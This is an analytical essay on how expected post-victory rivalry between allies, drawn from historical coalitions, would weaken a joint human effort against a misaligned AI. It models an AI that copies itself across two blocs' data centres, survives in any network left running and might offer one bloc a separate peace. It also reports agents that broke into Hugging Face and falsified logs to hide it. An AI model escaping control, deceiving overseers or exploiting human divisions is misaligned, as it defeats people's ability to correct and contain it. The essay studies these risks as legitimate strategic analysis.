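The worst clash between the allies came in January 1941. The Communists' New Fourth Army had been expanding in the lower Yangtze valley and had defeated Nationalist troops there the previous autumn. The Nationalist command ordered it to move north. Early that month its headquarters column of about 9,000 set off through southern Anhui, by a route the Nationalists said they had not authorized. Some 80,000 Nationalist troops surrounded it, and about 2,000 of the column escaped. Chiang declared the New Fourth Army disbanded, stopped paying the Communist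 forces and tightened the blockade. The Communists rebuilt the army north of the Yangtze.

Neither side left the war against Japan, and the alliance formally lasted until 1945, but cooperation on the battlefield largely ended. The Communists had launched their biggest offensive of the war in August 1940, attacking railways and Japanese posts across north China, and Japan had responded with a brutal campaign against the villages that supported them. The Communists did not attempt another offensive on that scale while Japan was strong. Mao's supporters later denounced Peng Dehuai, who had commanded the offensive, for revealing the army's strength to the Japanese.

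Rivalry is only one explanation for this caution. The reprisals alone were a good reason to avoid another offensive. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, both parties could also expect the United States to defeat Japan, so they would have been tempted to free-ride on American effort even if they had trusted each other. Historians doubt that Mao told his men to devote 70% of their effort to expansion, 20% to dealing with the Nationalists and 10% to fighting Japan. That instruction, which Nationalist writers often quote, comes from Nationalist sources. Chiang's troops around the Communist base are better evidence of rivalry, because neither free-riding nor Japanese strength explains why he kept them there.

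Chiang risked his best troops while Japan was threatening to destroy his government. Once the front had stabilised, he diverted more of them towards the Communists. The civil war resumed in full in 1946, and the Communists won it in 1949.

### The coalition against Napoleon

By early 1814 Austria, Russia, Prussia and Britain had pushed Napoleon back into France and begun to worry about what would replace him. Tsar Alexander I wanted to march on Paris and choose the next ruler. Klemens von Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, feared that this would leave Russia dominant in Europe. Metternich encouraged Prince Schwarzenberg, the Austrian who commanded the main allied army, to advance slowly while Metternich explored a negotiated peace.

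In February Napoleon used the allies' slow and divided advance to defeat Field Marshal Blücher's Prussian and Russian army four times within a week. Schwarzenberg was cautious by temperament, and Blücher had let his forces spread out, so politics was not the only cause of the defeats. Still, the episode is unusually direct evidence that worry about a partner's gains slowed an army in the field.

The defeats frightened the allies back together. In the Treaty of Chaumont in March, each of the four powers promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace. Britain also promised the other three £5 million for the year. The treaty was to last 20 years, so it also committed them to act together against France after the war. They entered Paris at the end of the month.

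The winners then nearly fought each other. At the Congress of Vienna, Alexander wanted most of Poland, and Prussia wanted the whole of Saxony to make up for the Polish land it would lose. Austria and Britain objected to both. In late December 1814 the Prussian chancellor, Karl August von Hardenberg, said that Prussia would treat further resistance over Saxony as grounds for war. On 3 January 1815 Austria and Britain signed a secret treaty with France, their recent enemy, in which each promised 150,000 men if one of them was attacked.

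By mid-February they had settled on a compromise. Prussia took about two-fifths of Saxony and received land on the Rhine, while Russia got most of what it wanted in Poland. On 1 March Napoleon landed in France from Elba, and by the end of the month the four powers had renewed their promises from Chaumont. Napoleon found a copy of the secret treaty in Paris and sent it to Alexander to try to split the coalition. Alexander was angry with Metternich but stayed in the war.

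Phillips and Wolford's model fits this sequence well. The quarrel broke out when France was weak, and Napoleon's return made it much less important, although the powers had already compromised by then. Davis shows that Alexander understood this logic. After Waterloo he opposed breaking up France, partly because he thought a continuing French threat would keep Prussia and Austria from acting independently in central Europe. In November 1815 the four victors signed a new alliance, and in 1818 they admitted France to their group.

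### Changing sides in civil wars

Factions in a civil war have more to fear from a strong partner than allies in most wars between states, because they have to live under whoever wins. Fotini Christia, a political scientist who interviewed former commanders in Afghanistan and Bosnia, argues in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012) that factions want to be on the winning side, but in a coalition small enough to leave them a good share of power. In her account, they abandon a partner that is becoming too strong, even if they share its religion or language, and justify the new alliance afterwards.

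Winning coalitions can fall out quickly, as one did in Afghanistan in the 1990s. Abdul Rashid Dostum, an Uzbek commander, helped Ahmad Shah Massoud's mostly Tajik forces take Kabul in 1992. In January 1994 he joined Massoud's enemy Gulbuddin Hekmatyar in attacking the city. After the Taliban captured Kabul in 1996, he allied with Massoud again. The Taliban threat made the factions' old quarrels less urgent, but only after they had lost the capital while divided.

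Christia's argument implies that an alliance can become less stable as it approaches victory, because its members need each other less. This would hurt the war effort much more than the slow disappointments of 1945. The argument probably applies less to states that are fighting far apart and can each defend their own borders than to partners who would have to share one capital or one army after the victory.

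### The coalitions that are missing from the record

The record covers only coalitions that formed, and the 26 in Phillips and Wolford's data all won. Those 26 exclude any alliance that lost because its members held back, and any that never formed because its possible members expected to quarrel. Both gaps make rivalry look less harmful than it is.

The first coalition against revolutionary France was one such failure, although its members were competing over spoils from a different war. In 1794 Britain agreed to pay for more than 60,000 Prussian troops to fight the French. But Prussia was also competing with its allies Russia and Austria over the partition of Poland, and it sent troops there while its army in the west did little. In 1795 it made a separate peace with France and took its share of Poland.

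Turkey and the United States cooperated against Iraq in 1991 and came close to an alliance against it in 2003. Wolford compares the successful negotiation with the failed one. In March 2003 the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops invade from its territory. Most Turks opposed the war, and the two governments had bargained hard over money. The Turkish government also feared that the war would strengthen the Kurds of northern Iraq and encourage Kurdish separatists at home, so part of the dispute was about the order that would follow victory. Because this alliance never formed, it cannot appear in a list of winning coalitions.

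Danger can also bias the comparison in the other direction. Wolford finds that states prefer partners who share their aims, but become less choosy when a partner would add a lot of military strength. Governments therefore tend to accept the partners they trust least when they most need help, as Britain did with the Soviet Union in 1941. Such allies may fight hard because they fear the enemy, so a historian who compared them with friendlier coalitions in smaller wars could wrongly conclude that distrust does no harm.

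Wolford describes military cooperation as a transaction in which states demand compensation for their costs and risks, sometimes in money and sometimes as influence over the spoils. If a coalition's leader has already compensated its partners, the coalition may show little sign of rivalry during the war, even though the expected quarrel was serious enough to require compensation.

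## How would expected competition weaken a joint effort against a misaligned AI?

The victors of 1815, 1913 and 1945 competed over land, thrones and spheres of influence. States or companies that defeated a misaligned AI would still have the technology that produced it, and would have to settle who builds the next one. The evidence on how this prospect would affect their joint effort is all indirect. It comes from abstract arguments, a model of a different conflict, role-playing exercises and the diplomacy of two governments that are not fighting an AI.

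### What the winners would compete for

The most tangible prize would be the surviving computing capacity, meaning data centres, their specialised chips and their power supply. Allies can count chips and megawatts, so in theory they could share them equally. But every data centre stands on some country's territory, and a foreign partner keeps its share only as long as the host allows.

If a fight with an AI wrecked data centres on both sides, the ability to replace chips might matter more than the number that survived. An equal split of the remaining chips could become very unequal within a few years. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia processor Chinese buyers can license, and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own. China has leverage too, because the electronics industry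 needs gallium, germanium and antimony. China had suspended a ban on exporting all three to the United States, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026.

The winners would also inherit model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI system behaves. Weights are expensive to create but can be copied for almost nothing. If two allies both have them, neither gains an advantage over the other from them, and an ally that shares its weights can't take them back or be sure that its partner has deleted them. The know-how for training such systems is even harder to divide, because much of it is in engineers' heads.

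Only one ally could lead in building a successor, an AI as powerful as the defeated one but controllable. American leaders already talk about AI in these terms. Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins," using his abbreviation for super intelligence, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*. Bessent said of the same race, "We must stay ahead."

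A lead in AI would bring economic and military advantages. The economic gains are the easiest to share, since money is divisible and both sides can grow richer at once. Military superiority is relative, so one side's gain is the other's loss. An ally might accept second place in return for money or guarantees, and some proposals for sharing the gains from AI rely on this. But the ally making these promises would have just become much stronger, so its partner couldn't be sure it would keep them. Dividing territory, as the winners did in 1945, can leave the balance of power between allies roughly unchanged, but a lead in AI would shift it. In Phillips and Wolford's model, such a shift is what endangers a winning coalition.

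### The argument that people need not unite

According to one argument, rivalry among people might matter very little. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Suppose also that the people are divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and each as good as the AI at gaining influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people would keep 99% of all influence.

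The researcher Jessica Taylor made this argument, and Paul Christiano named the premise it needs in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of influence. Christiano means flexible influence, which people can use for whatever they later decide they want.

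In a simple model, the AI and 99 groups play a game in which they all have the same options and compete for shares of a fixed total. Each group can use whatever strategy the AI chooses, so all 100 players are in the same position and each can expect 1% of the total.

This requires the total to stay fixed, or at least that people don't shrink their own part of it by fighting each other. Suppose the 99 groups destroy half of their resources in quarrels that the AI stays out of. They have 49.5 units left and the AI has 1, so its share rises only from 1% to about 2%. But if the AI starts with a third of all resources, the same destruction raises its share to a half. Copying the AI does not solve this, because its advantage is that nobody is attacking it, and a group can't copy that while its neighbours are attacking it.

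The groups could also lose one at a time. Suppose the AI and 99 groups start with equal resources, and the AI fights the groups in turn while the others watch. The winner of each fight takes the loser's resources, and the odds in each fight are proportional to strength. The AI's chances of winning successive fights are then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 99/100, so its chance of winning them all is 1%, the same as its original share of the resources. In this case, fighting the AI one at a time does not hurt the groups on average.

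The result changes if strength counts for more. If the odds in each fight depend on the square of each side's strength, the AI has about a 27% chance of taking everything. If the stronger side always wins and the opening fight between equals is a coin toss, it has a 50% chance. If all 99 groups fought together under the squared odds, the AI's chance would be about one in 10,000. These calculations are illustrations, not part of Taylor's or Christiano's argument, and nobody knows which odds would apply to a real AI. They do show that the argument is least reliable where early victories make later ones much easier, as they might for an AI that can immediately run copies of itself on captured computers.

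Groups that expect to compete after defeating the AI are more tempted to stand by while it weakens a neighbour. Standing by saves a group's own resources and may leave it with a weaker competitor later. With 99 small groups, each gains little from the fall of one neighbour, but with only two blocs, each has much more to gain from its rival's decline.

Wei Dai, who debated the essay with Christiano, doubted that people could copy an AI's strategies, because some would be too complex to understand. He also argued that an AI that respected its users' mistakes would do much worse than one that correctly understood and pursued their goals, especially if unaligned AIs could exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that users could ask their AI to gain flexible influence for them instead of giving it narrow instructions. But he worried that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI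 because it seemed like a good idea at the time. A bloc that fears falling behind its rival has a reason to take that risk.

Dai also pointed out that if the assumption were false, it would make sense to try to gain a large enough advantage to take over the world and prevent unaligned AIs from arising, or to try to get governments to coordinate. A rival would see an attempt to gain that advantage as a threat in its own right, which would make coordination harder.

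### Two blocs and an AI that has spread through both

Suppose two blocs of countries, A and B, each run about half of the world's AI data centres. A misaligned system trained by a company in A has copied itself into both networks, and neither bloc can remove it from the other's computers. Each bloc can shut down its own data centres, commit computing power to the defence and tell the other what it knows, but any of these steps could leave it weaker relative to the other after the victory.

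Shutting down data centres limits what an AI can do, because it needs computers to run on. It also stops the services that depend on those data centres and the training of new models. If B keeps its data centres running while A's are shut down, B will be ahead when the emergency ends.

This is more or less tempting depending on how much the outcome relies on both blocs. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the spoils are worth 100, and the blocs split them equally if both shut down or neither does. If only A shuts down, B later gets 70 and A gets 30.

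| | If the AI can survive in either network | If one shutdown does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Both shut down | 90% chance of victory; each expects 45 | 90% chance of victory; each expects 45 |
| Only A shuts down | 40% chance; A expects 12, B expects 28 | 75% chance; A expects 22.5, B expects 52.5 |
| Neither shuts down | 10% chance; each expects 5 | 50% chance; each expects 25 |

In the middle column, each bloc does better by shutting down, whatever the other does. In the right-hand column, each does better by staying online, whatever the other does, so both end up with 25 instead of 45. If A has shut down, B does better by also shutting down only if staying online would cut the chance of victory from 90% to less than about 64%. The numbers leave out each bloc's stake in its own survival, which would be a further reason to shut down.

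Expected rivalry would therefore weaken an alliance less against an AI that could recover from any network left running than against most human enemies. In the hold-up models, one ally's effort can fully replace the other's, but that isn't true here because the AI could recover in a bloc that stayed online, undoing the other bloc's work.

An ally is more likely to cheat by making a small exception. B might turn off 95% of its data centres but keep one isolated site training its next model, believing the isolation protects the site. If B is right, it gains a lead at little risk, but if it is wrong, the AI survives there. A might suspect this and keep a site of its own, as the allies in the earlier reserve example hold back strength to protect themselves from each other.

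Even an honest shutdown by both sides preserves whatever lead one bloc already has. The bloc that is behind may think it was about to catch up and suspect its partner of using the emergency to prevent that.

A bloc should be more willing to commit computing power than troops, since allies in the reserve example commit more when what they commit survives. A chip that spends a month searching for copies of the AI is still there afterwards, whereas an army loses the soldiers who die at the front.

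A bloc that spends a month on defence makes no progress on a successor that month, while the other bloc may be working on its own. Machines that join a common defence may also be exposed to the AI or to the partner's spies.

Learning how to detect and control the misaligned AI would also help a bloc build a controllable successor, so rivalry might make both blocs work harder on this, much as Niou and Zeigler's rivals build more arms. But rivalry would also give each bloc a reason to keep its results private, and the two teams might then spend months solving the same problem separately.

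Warnings about an escaped AI are most useful early, when only the bloc where it escaped knows about it. If the number of compromised computers doubles every day, it grows about a thousandfold during a ten-day delay while officials decide what to leave out of the warning.

A has reason to hold back, because a full warning would reveal which of its systems are vulnerable, what its best model can do and how its security services noticed the intrusion. Defenders in B would probably most want a copy of the escaped model's weights, to study and to build tools that recognise it, but those weights are one of the spoils that A and B would compete for after the win. A could share only technical signs of infection, such as the addresses that the AI connects to, but these would become useless once the AI changed its behaviour.

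A bloc's reluctance to share information also depends on when it thinks its partner could use that information against it. A might still decide that warning B about a weakness in A's power grid is worth the risk if B could exploit it only after the victory, but if B could exploit it immediately, A has a reason for secrecy unrelated to competition after the victory.

### A model of divided opposition

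In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) calculate the harm that disunity does in a different struggle, between a public movement that wants AI to help workers without replacing them and those pushing for unrestricted deployment. They ask why people whose jobs are safe for now don't support the artists, actors and writers who are already losing work.

In their model, two sides fight a series of battles. A divided side sends one part at a time, and the odds in each battle are proportional to the strength of the parts fighting it. A side loses the war when its defeats outnumber its victories by the number of its parts. Two equal blocs that fight separately therefore fight each battle at half their combined strength, but lose the war only if they fall two battles behind.

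Applying their formula to two blocs and a single AI gives these chances of victory:

| AI's strength compared with both blocs together | Blocs united | Blocs separate |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 80% | 86% |
| One half | 67% | 67% |
| Equal | 50% | 43% |
| Twice as strong | 33% | 24% |
| Four times as strong | 20% | 12% |

Uniting helps the two blocs only if the AI is more than half as strong as they are together. Against a weaker AI, the second chance they get by fighting separately is worth more than the extra strength they gain by uniting. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is the best choice against a sufficiently strong enemy, and that the chance of winning falls towards zero as the opposition splits into more parts.

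If the AI is twice as strong as the blocs but consists of ten copies that fight separately, united blocs win 80% of the time and separate blocs win 84%. So whether the AI's copies would work together matters at least as much here as whether governments would.

Park and Tegmark then ask when members would agree to unite. Any member can veto it, and each must give up an amount c up front. Victory gives a member a benefit b in every future period. Members discount later periods at a rate r, so victory is worth b/(e^r − 1) today. A member agrees only if that value, multiplied by how much uniting raises the chance of victory, is more than c.

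For two blocs facing an AI twice as strong as they are, uniting adds about 9.5 percentage points, close to the largest gain at any AI strength. If r is 0.1 a year, a bloc would give up at most about 90% of one year's benefit to unite. If r is 0.5, as it might be for a government that rarely looks past the next election, the bloc would give up only 15%.

Members may also refuse to unite because they underestimate the harm, expect to gain from the enemy's victory, or think that victory or defeat is already certain and uniting would change nothing.

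This model leaves out rivalry after victory, but it can be added by lowering b, each bloc's gain from defeating the AI. If a later contest would destroy half of that gain, each bloc would give up only half as much to unite. A bloc that expected to be worse off under its rival than under the AI would have a negative b, and would refuse to unite even if it had to give up nothing. A misaligned AI could exploit this by offering one bloc a separate peace.

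Park and Tegmark call their historical evidence preliminary. One of their cases is Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter organisation created by packaging companies. Its advertisements blamed individuals for waste. Park and Tegmark argue that the advertisements also divided environmentalists who wanted to clean up litter from those who wanted less packaging. The example shows that a threatened industry can benefit from a split among its critics. But Park and Tegmark chose cases that fit their prediction, so the cases can't show how often disunity decides a conflict. Their model is mainly useful here for showing how much unity might be worth under stated assumptions.

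### What happens in exercises

In RAND's 2025 role-playing exercises, players wanted to cooperate with China against rogue AI agents while keeping the rivalry in mind. But everyone played on the American side, so nobody had to send Beijing a warning that exposed an American weakness, or decide whether to believe a warning from Beijing. The exercises could show that players recognised the conflict between the two aims, but not how much that conflict would weaken the joint effort.

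The people who run Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI, reviewed 43 games in 2024. The recurring themes they listed included the emergence of international agreements and challenges to how well those agreements held. This roughly fits the hold-up and commitment arguments. But players bring their own expectations about great powers, and the rules reward certain choices, so the games are weak evidence that real governments would behave the same way.

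### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The two governments negotiating in 2026 are already rivals, but the danger they share is still mostly in the future. They have agreed in outline to tell each other about incidents. The United States has tightened its restrictions on computing power, and neither government has called for a general slowdown.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel and the dialogue. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House did not say when the incident channel would start working. It also left open which incidents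 would count and what each side would share, according to a report by the Greek site InfoCom.

The details of the planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents will determine how much each side gives up by using it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A high threshold like Chan's would protect more secrets, but in the two-bloc scenario the warning would arrive after the AI had spread.

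Triolo also says the channel's durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information. That summer, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A government might hesitate to report such an incident because a rival would learn from a full account both that the agents had escaped control and how capable they were.

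The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. Sharing test methods carries relatively little risk, because they reveal less about how to build a model than its weights do. A report on the Taiwanese site UDN said both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next meeting, but no other source gives that date. A report published as a Caixin opinion column on 24 November gave only the month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

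The United States and China competed over computing power even as they discussed cooperating on AI. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Three days after the rule came out, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to the Chinese account, promised to cooperate more on AI.

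The rule was made for the AI race and is unrelated to fighting a misaligned system, but if such a system spread, Chinese teams could not work on American servers unless Washington relaxed the rule. Bessent also treats the race as a form of defence. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The Hugging Face incident is hard to reconcile with his claim about Chinese models. If other officials share his view, the United States could describe almost any use of its computing power as a contribution to the defence, including training models to compete with China.

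Trump's statements on slowing AI development vary. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. VOA reported that he also opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. In Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A government could coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control while developing it as fast as it can.

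According to TechRadar, neither government has explained how the leaders' agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement requires neither side to give up capability, which may be why it was easy to reach.

Rivalry is not the only explanation for these limits. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", and a leader who believes that has little reason to slow down even if he trusts Beijing completely. His remark about who "wins SI" is better evidence of rivalry. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

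On 30 November, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and OpenAI head Sam Altman published essays urging more caution in developing AI. Several Chinese academics and advisers rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong that week, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development matters above all else and that restrictions should target systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, argued that scientific evidence and market conditions should set the pace, not powerful people with interests of their own.

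These experts' reaction resembles what a bloc that is behind might think of a proposed shutdown in the two-bloc scenario, though they do not speak for the Chinese government and were responding to companies, not the US government. They also favoured working with the United States on safety risks, and Gong suggested mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

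## Does the risk of losing everything override the rivalry?

If a misaligned AI wins, its human opponents have nothing left to compete for. A government that held back half its computing power to use against its partner would lose that half along with everything else. Allies who understand this should commit all they have, however little they trust each other. The contest model can test this objection.

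### Adding survival to the contest

In that model the allies win with probability v/(v + V), where V is the value of the spoils and v is what victory is worth to each ally. So far v has included only the spoils. Suppose each ally also loses an amount S, its survival stake, if the enemy wins. The calculations that follow are original to this reference.

Suppose each ally survives if they beat the enemy, no matter which of them comes out ahead later. With a survival stake of S, beating the enemy is worth S + V/2 to each ally if they split V peacefully and S + V/4 if they fight over it. If S equals V, expecting a fight lowers the allies' chance of winning from 60% to 56%. If S is four times V, it lowers the chance only from 82% to 81%. Without a survival stake, the chance fell from 33% to 20%, so the objection is right in this case.

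The result changes if the ally that loses the later fight does not survive. The allies then fight over S + V. As before, the fight uses up half the prize, so victory over the enemy is worth (S + V)/4 to each. Expecting that fight lowers their chance of beating the enemy from 60% to 33% if S equals V, and from 82% to 56% if S is four times V.

| Allies' chance of beating the enemy | S = 0 | S = V | S = 4V |
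|---|---|---|---|
| They split the spoils peacefully | 33% | 60% | 82% |
| They fight, and the loser survives | 20% | 56% | 81% |
| They fight, and the loser forfeits half of S | 20% | 47% | 73% |
| They fight, and the loser forfeits all of S | 20% | 33% | 56% |

A large survival stake therefore cancels the effect of rivalry only if the allies do not threaten each other's survival. When they don't, free-riding lowers their chance of winning more than rivalry does. Two allies who chose their effort together would win 75% of the time if S equals V and 90% if S is four times V. Acting separately lowers their chance of winning by 15 and 8 percentage points in those two cases, while expecting a fight after the win lowers it by 4 and 1.

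The rivalry matters again when allies doubt the danger. An ally that sees only a one-in-ten chance that the AI would destroy it should count a tenth of S. If S is 4V, the ally counts it as 0.4V, and expecting a harmless quarrel over the spoils then lowers the chance of victory from 47% to 39%.

These figures favor the allies because the model assumes that the enemy fights only for the spoils. A misaligned AI might also fight for its survival if its aims required it to keep running, since people would presumably shut it down after defeating it. If the AI's stake is S + V, allies who expect a fight to the death with each other win 20% of the time, however large S is. Allies who threaten only each other's spoils win 46% of the time if S is four times V.

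In the earlier example in which allies keep reserves, each ally committed 37% of its strength when only the spoils were at stake. If S is four times V and each ally's survival is safe from its partner, each commits 78%, and they win 61% of the time, compared with 67% if both held nothing back. But if the loser of the later fight loses everything, each ally again commits 37%, even if S is a thousand times V, because a bigger survival stake raises the importance of beating the AI and of beating the partner by the same proportion.

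### Is defeat by a rival as bad as defeat by an AI?

During the Second World War, scientists considered whether an atomic explosion might destroy the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote him as an extreme example of putting humanity before national security, but they assume that governments think differently. In their analysis of a race to build superintelligence, a state regards being at an adversary's total mercy as no better than human extinction.

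Governments have some grounds for that fear. Katzke and Futerman point out that in 2024 Dario Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably expect an American victory to be permanent. The losers of earlier rivalries could hope to rearm or outlive the winner, but a state with a controllable superintelligence might prevent any recovery.

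The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a deeper reason to fear human winners in his essay *An even deeper atheism*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, has argued that a superintelligence with slightly wrong values could make the future almost worthless. The stock example is a "paperclipper", an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Two sets of values may agree in everyday life but lead to completely different worlds if someone with enormous power pursues each as far as possible. Carlsmith points out that this argument also applies to powerful people, whose values differ too, and asks whether some people would be "human paperclippers" to each other.

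Carlsmith thinks a great many people would use the power to impose their values on everyone else far better than a paperclipper would, both by not killing everyone and by making the future a good place to live. In the series *Game of Thrones*, Queen Cersei stays behind to secure her throne while others fight an invading army of the dead, in case they win. Anyone who behaves like that when the danger is real, Carlsmith writes, is "a serious asshole". But he thinks people coexist partly because nobody has had enough power to impose their values on everyone else, and a victory over an AI might give one of the allies that power.

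His next essay, *Being nicer than Clippy*, offers a way to decide when a partner's victory would threaten survival. Carlsmith separates the fear that AIs will kill people, rob them or overthrow their governments from the fear that AIs will end up controlling most of the future's resources. He imagines a group of law-abiding people who love making paperclips and who, through hard work and honest trade, gradually become the most powerful group in the world. Everyone else keeps their rights and more than enough to live on. Carlsmith would still consider it a catastrophic waste if nearly all the universe's resources became paperclips. But he compares the competition for those resources to two countries racing to settle empty land, not to one country invading another.

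An ally keeps its survival stake if it expects to lose that kind of competition, but not if it expects to be conquered. Both futures may begin with a partner gaining a lead in AI, so the weaker ally must guess which will follow.

Some writers think a human winner could be worse than an AI. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares a takeover by an AI with one by a person or small group using AI. He argues that people who seize power are more likely than others to be callous and self-obsessed, and that they may be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely in an AI. Developers also train AI systems to be kind and honest more consistently than people are taught to be. However, a takeover by an AI would show that its training had failed, and nobody could be confident about its values. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success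 rather than kindness.

Davidson leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad, but he calls his essay a rough note. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people who had considered the question earlier had concluded the opposite. Davidson is also comparing coups, whereas a rival government that won a race might still answer to courts, voters or a party, so his argument applies best to an ally that expects a small clique to control its partner's AI. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* does not rank the two dangers and treats both as forms of "unilateral imposition".

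An ally's nuclear weapons also affect how much it has to fear from its partner. Katzke and Futerman note that a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it could stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening retaliation. An ally that expects its nuclear forces to remain usable after the AI's defeat may worry that its partner will take the larger share of the spoils, but it has little reason to fear conquest, so the danger from the AI should dominate its decisions. An ally without nuclear weapons, or one that expects its partner's next AI to find its submarines, has more reason to hold back.

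The earlier historical cases fit this pattern. Rivalry with the Soviet Union led Britain to hold back little, and Britain did not expect the Soviets to conquer it. Chiang Kai-shek kept an army in reserve against the Communists, and he could expect to lose his government to them. Two cases prove little, especially since Chiang and Mao had to share one country, but they give some reason to ask what an ally thinks its partner could do to it, as well as how dangerous the common enemy is.

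### Would there be enough for everyone?

An optimist can argue that victory would bring so much wealth that no sensible ally would fight over it. The engineer Eric Drexler made this argument in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), using the example of two parties dividing resources. If the total is fixed, one party can gain only at the other's expense. If it grows by half, one party can still leave the other worse off than before by taking 90%. But if it grows a thousandfold, even the party left with 10% ends up far richer than it was.

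Drexler assumes that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so each doubling adds the same amount of value. The table applies this to two parties that start with equal resources. Its figures are calculated from his assumptions, and he presents the argument with graphs.

| Gain in value compared with today | Resources grow by half | Resources grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Taking half | 0.41 | 6.91 |
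| Taking 90% | 0.99 | 7.50 |
| Being left with 10% | −1.20 | 5.30 |

Taking a 90% share more than doubles a party's gain if growth is modest, but increases it by less than a tenth if growth is thousandfold. Drexler adds that trying to take everything provokes conflict, so the attempt has a negative return after allowing for the risk.

The risk is essential to his argument. Taking 90% instead of half is worth an extra 0.59 in both cases, because a logarithmic scale depends only on proportions, but growth increases what a fight could destroy. Suppose a grab for 90% always succeeds unless it starts a war that wipes out all the growth. With modest growth, a party should accept up to a 59% chance of that war. With thousandfold growth, it should accept no more than 8%. Abundance would therefore deter a destructive fight much better than it would deter a grab that does little damage and is certain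 to succeed, such as one made by an ally with overwhelming military superiority.

A later article with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that the logarithmic formula overstates the temptation, because most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million. It acknowledges that the abundance argument's main weakness is that some people value power over others, and that insecurity doesn't disappear when everyone becomes rich. The article maintains that a defence can be stable even between very unequal parties, but leaves the case for this to further work. Without such a defence, a weaker ally may still fear that its partner's larger share threatens its survival, even though abundance makes the spoils less important.

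### Two models of a race to superintelligence

Two recent analyses examine whether states that fear losing control of AI would still race each other to build it. Both concern the period before any AI has escaped, but racing states, like allies against a dangerous AI, have to weigh what a rival might do to them against what the AI might do to everyone.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. A rival that expected to be at the owner's mercy might attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat every army would also be the worst one to lose control of, and the rapid progress needed to create such a lead would leave little time to make it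 safe. Even if the project succeeded, the few people controlling the system could overthrow their own government.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, meaning that each side prefers to hold back if the other does but races if it expects the other to race. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table in their paper gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which contradicts their definition.) If a state believed its rival would hold back with probability q, it would expect 10q from holding back and 1 + q from racing, so it should hold back if q is above one in nine. Even weak verification could provide that much trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race even if it were sure the other would hold back.

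The result depends on states wanting security rather than supremacy. A government that preferred winning alone to mutual restraint would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and Trump's remark about winning the race sounds more like that preference. The dangers Katzke and Futerman list are a reason to think he is wrong about the payoff, but governments act on the payoffs they expect.

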